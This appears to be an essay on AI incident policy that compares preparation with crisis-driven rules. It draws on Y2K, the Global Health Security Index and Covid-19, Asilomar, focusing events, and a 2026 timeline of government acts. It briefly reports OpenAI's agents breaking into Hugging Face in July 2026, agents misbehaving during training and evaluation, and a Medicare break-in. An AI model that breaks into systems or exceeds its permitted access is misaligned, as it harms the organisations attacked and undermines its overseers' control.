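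The Cooperation Center tried to compare countries more fairly by dividing each one's spending by a measure of how many automated systems it had. It concluded that costs were roughly proportional to dependence on technology. If so, the adjusted figures should have been similar everywhere, but they ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden, which is 159 times as much.

Falling prices explain a lot of the difference in spending. Repairing a line of business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996 and only a few cents later. If Sweden paid $1.50 a line and Bulgaria 3 cents, price alone would account for a 50-fold difference, and Sweden would have repaired only about three times as much software per system as Bulgaria. These assumptions favour the centre, since Sweden probably did some of its work at the lower price.

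The results are as hard to compare as the spending. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Australia, reported no incidents on the centre's website, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. Japan required institutions even in its most remote regions to report any glitch that might be related to Y2K. *IYCC Conference Call (5)*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that most other governments may have collected only serious cases. Thorough reporting could therefore make a country look badly prepared.

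Some harm also came to light after the official reports. At a hospital in Sheffield, a computer miscalculated women's ages after the date change and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the error until May 2000.

The sceptics have a better case on embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery. In late 1998 and early 1999 experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail, but tests in late 1999 pointed to 0.001 per cent. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that many small firms and schools had done little and had few problems, so most organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke. That is reasonable advice for a school's computer but poor advice for a bank, because a bank's errors can spread into other companies' records before anyone notices them.

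Koskinen, the committee and the centre all had a stake in showing that the money was well spent. But programmers could set a test system's clock forward and watch it fail, which showed that the danger to large financial and administrative systems was real. Repairing those systems was probably worthwhile, but some of the spending on chips was not. AI evaluators have no equally direct way to test what next year's models will do.

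The centre also found that national coordinators predicted their own countries' results more accurately than outsiders did. It thought the coordinators were cautious because everyone would learn on a known date whether they had been right. A lab assessing its own safety has no such date, so its assessments deserve less trust.

### Preparedness scores and Covid-19

A preparedness score is useful only if countries with high scores do better in a real emergency. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on matters such as laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency plans. The United States came first, with 83.5 out of 100, and Britain second. Within months, both had some of the world's highest numbers of reported Covid-19 deaths. Several studies in 2020 found either no useful relationship between the scores and reported deaths, or more reported deaths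 in countries with higher scores.

Reported deaths were a misleading measure. Countries with few tests and poor death records missed most of their Covid-19 deaths and also tended to have low scores. The disease was far more dangerous to old people, who make up a larger share of the population in rich countries. Two invented countries of 10 million people show how this can distort a comparison.

| | Country A | Country B |
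|---|---|---|
| Preparedness score | 75 | 30 |
| Reported Covid-19 deaths | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Deaths expected at world-average rates for people of the same ages | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Excess deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Country A did about three times better than Country B once researchers count the deaths that B missed and adjust for A's older population. On reported deaths alone, A appears to have done nine times worse.

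In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues made corrections of this kind to data from the first two years of the pandemic and found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates. Some of the researchers had helped create the index, so they had an interest in the result, but the reasons for the corrections are sound. A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* also allowed for age and missing data, but looked separately at how many people caught the virus and how many of those died. It found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either outcome. People caught the virus less often in countries where they trusted their government and each other.

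The index therefore probably measured something useful, but researchers still disagree about how much. Even with corrected data, the United States did much worse than its score suggested. The index could measure a country's laboratories and plans, but not whether its leaders would use them. An AI index that gave points for a contact list and an emergency law would have the same weakness, so it should be used alongside timed tests.

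### What voters reward

Politicians have little reason to pay for preparation if nobody notices it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in American counties with votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but not where it had spent more on preparation. They estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

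The estimate of $15 saved per dollar depends on a statistical comparison between counties, and those that win preparation grants may differ from the rest in other ways. The National Institute of Building Sciences used engineering models to estimate in 2017 that federal grants for such work saved $6 per dollar. Both figures favour preparation, but they come from hazards such as floods and storms, which have long records of damage that AI lacks.

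To estimate potential losses, Carpenter (2026) proposes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. If insurers priced the same scenario before and after a hospital group added a manual backup, a minister could use the difference to estimate what the backup was worth. The estimate would depend on an invented scenario, so insurers should publish their assumptions.

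Voters may undervalue preparation partly because they can't see a repaired weakness the way they can see a relief payment, which has a date and an amount. If a ministry publishes the weakness it found, what it fixed and how the next test went, opposition politicians and journalists at least have some evidence for judging the preparation.

### Asilomar

The 1975 Asilomar conference is the usual example of scientists agreeing on rules before anyone was hurt. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, and some feared that a bacterium carrying tumour virus genes might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, and researchers apparently did.

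About 140 people, most of them scientists, met the following February. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. For riskier work, researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and they would postpone the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years as evidence of safety accumulated.

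No known outbreak has come from recombinant DNA research. The precautions agreed at Asilomar may have prevented one, or the danger may have been small from the start, as the later relaxation of the rules suggests. Asilomar is therefore better evidence that people can agree on rules before a disaster than that the rules saved lives.

The agreement was also narrow. The organisers left out biological weapons. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was building a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. The NIH guidelines bound only federally funded researchers, who made up most of the field in 1975, when few companies were involved. Berg later doubted that the approach would work as well once many scientists worked for companies. Most leading AI researchers now do, and a pause would delay products their employers want to sell.

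### The case that rules come from crises

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone. A crisis can make officials drop objections that seemed firm a month earlier. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls such shocks focusing events. They are sudden and rare, they cause harm or show that greater harm is possible, and officials and the public learn of them at about the same time.

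The financial crisis of 2007–08 is the strongest of the three cases in Wilkinson and colleagues' paper. All the major economies were in trouble at once, and experts understood how a failing bank could bring down others. Central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board from an existing forum and made banks hold more capital. Poorer countries also suffered but had little influence over the new rules.

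WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries in one day in May 2017. It hit about a third of hospital trusts in England and cost the health service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain then reorganised its response to cyberattacks, drawing on a national cyber centre set up shortly before the attack. Almost no new international rules followed, because no international body had authority over the problem.

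Covid-19 did far more damage than either, but by Wilkinson and colleagues' account it led to little lasting international governance, so a disaster's scale evidently does not determine how much governance follows. Governments disputed where the virus came from and blamed each other, and the WHO could not make them cooperate.

Birkland's work helps explain the difference. He found that American earthquakes led Congress to discuss how to reduce future damage, because seismologists and engineers were organised and had proposals ready. No comparable group worked on hurricanes, and after those Congress talked mainly about relief. Congress had argued about an oil spill law since the 1970s, and it passed one 17 months after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989.

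Wilkinson and colleagues chose their three cases to illustrate different kinds of response, so the cases can't show how often crises lead to rules. Their paper also describes governments acting without a sudden disaster to force them. In 2016 they used a draft prepared years earlier to agree to phase down a group of refrigerant gases that warm the climate. A crisis may well be the most common reason for governments to act, but it isn't the only one, and waiting for a crisis means accepting the harm it does to people.

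### What governments did in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is a small test of both views. The table lists the main official acts of the year before and after it.

| Date in 2026 | Official act | Earlier step | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | California's SB 53 takes effect | Passed in 2025 | Yes |
| February | UN General Assembly appoints its AI panel | Created in August 2025 | No |
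| March | British MPs propose a power to order AI shutdowns | None known | Not law |
| 14 May | NIST holds a workshop on AI incidents | White House plan of July 2025 | No |
| 1 July | UN panel publishes its first report | Members appointed in February | No |
| **11–13 July** | **OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face** | | |
| August | EU powers over general-purpose models take effect | AI Act of 2024 | Yes |
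| September | Senator Edward Markey proposes a board to investigate AI and cyber incidents | None known | Not law |
| 21 September | UN panel publishes a brief on AI agents | Panel already at work | No |
| 25 September | White House confirms an incident channel with China | Talks under way by May | No published text |
| 29 September | AI companies sign the White House accord | None known | No |
| 4 October | President Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | None known | No |
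| 16 October | NIST, NSA and CISA publish their practices | May workshop | No |
| November | California sues OpenAI | Existing law | No ruling yet |

NIST's work is the clearest case of preparation that began before July. More than 400 people took part in its workshop, ExecutiveGov reports. NIST's agenda lists a panel on who should do what in an incident involving AI agents. One of the speakers came from Hugging Face, which was the victim of such an incident two months later. The incident response practices issued in October build on the workshop, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

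The July incidents probably influenced what NIST finished first. In May, Raunak and Cihon described two planned projects, one on attacks against AI systems and one on misuse and malfunction. The October practices cover a narrower subject, agents that misbehave during training and evaluation, as some did in July. NIST's broader revision of its incident guidance has no deadlines, according to MeriTalk. Officials had material from the workshop to use, and the break-in may have led them to work faster.

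The accord and the Super Intelligence Force fit the crisis view better, because neither has a known predecessor and both appeared within three months of the break-in. But neither binds a lab, and the only binding rules in the table came from laws that legislators had passed in 2024 and 2025. That early work also had limits, since California's law did not cover the Medicare break-in.

The order of events cannot show what caused them. Officials might have set up a task force in October anyway, because models were improving quickly and labs had disclosed other incidents by then. The July incident was also a weak test of the crisis view, because nobody died and the damage did not hit all the major powers at once. Wilkinson and colleagues consider such shared damage one of the conditions for lasting change.

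Four months is too soon to expect a law. Congress took 17 months to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and 22 months to pass its main banking reform after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Counting from July 2026, the same intervals end in December 2027 and May 2028. If Congress has passed a law on AI incidents by then, anyone can compare its text with the notes from the May workshop to see how much of it was ready beforehand.
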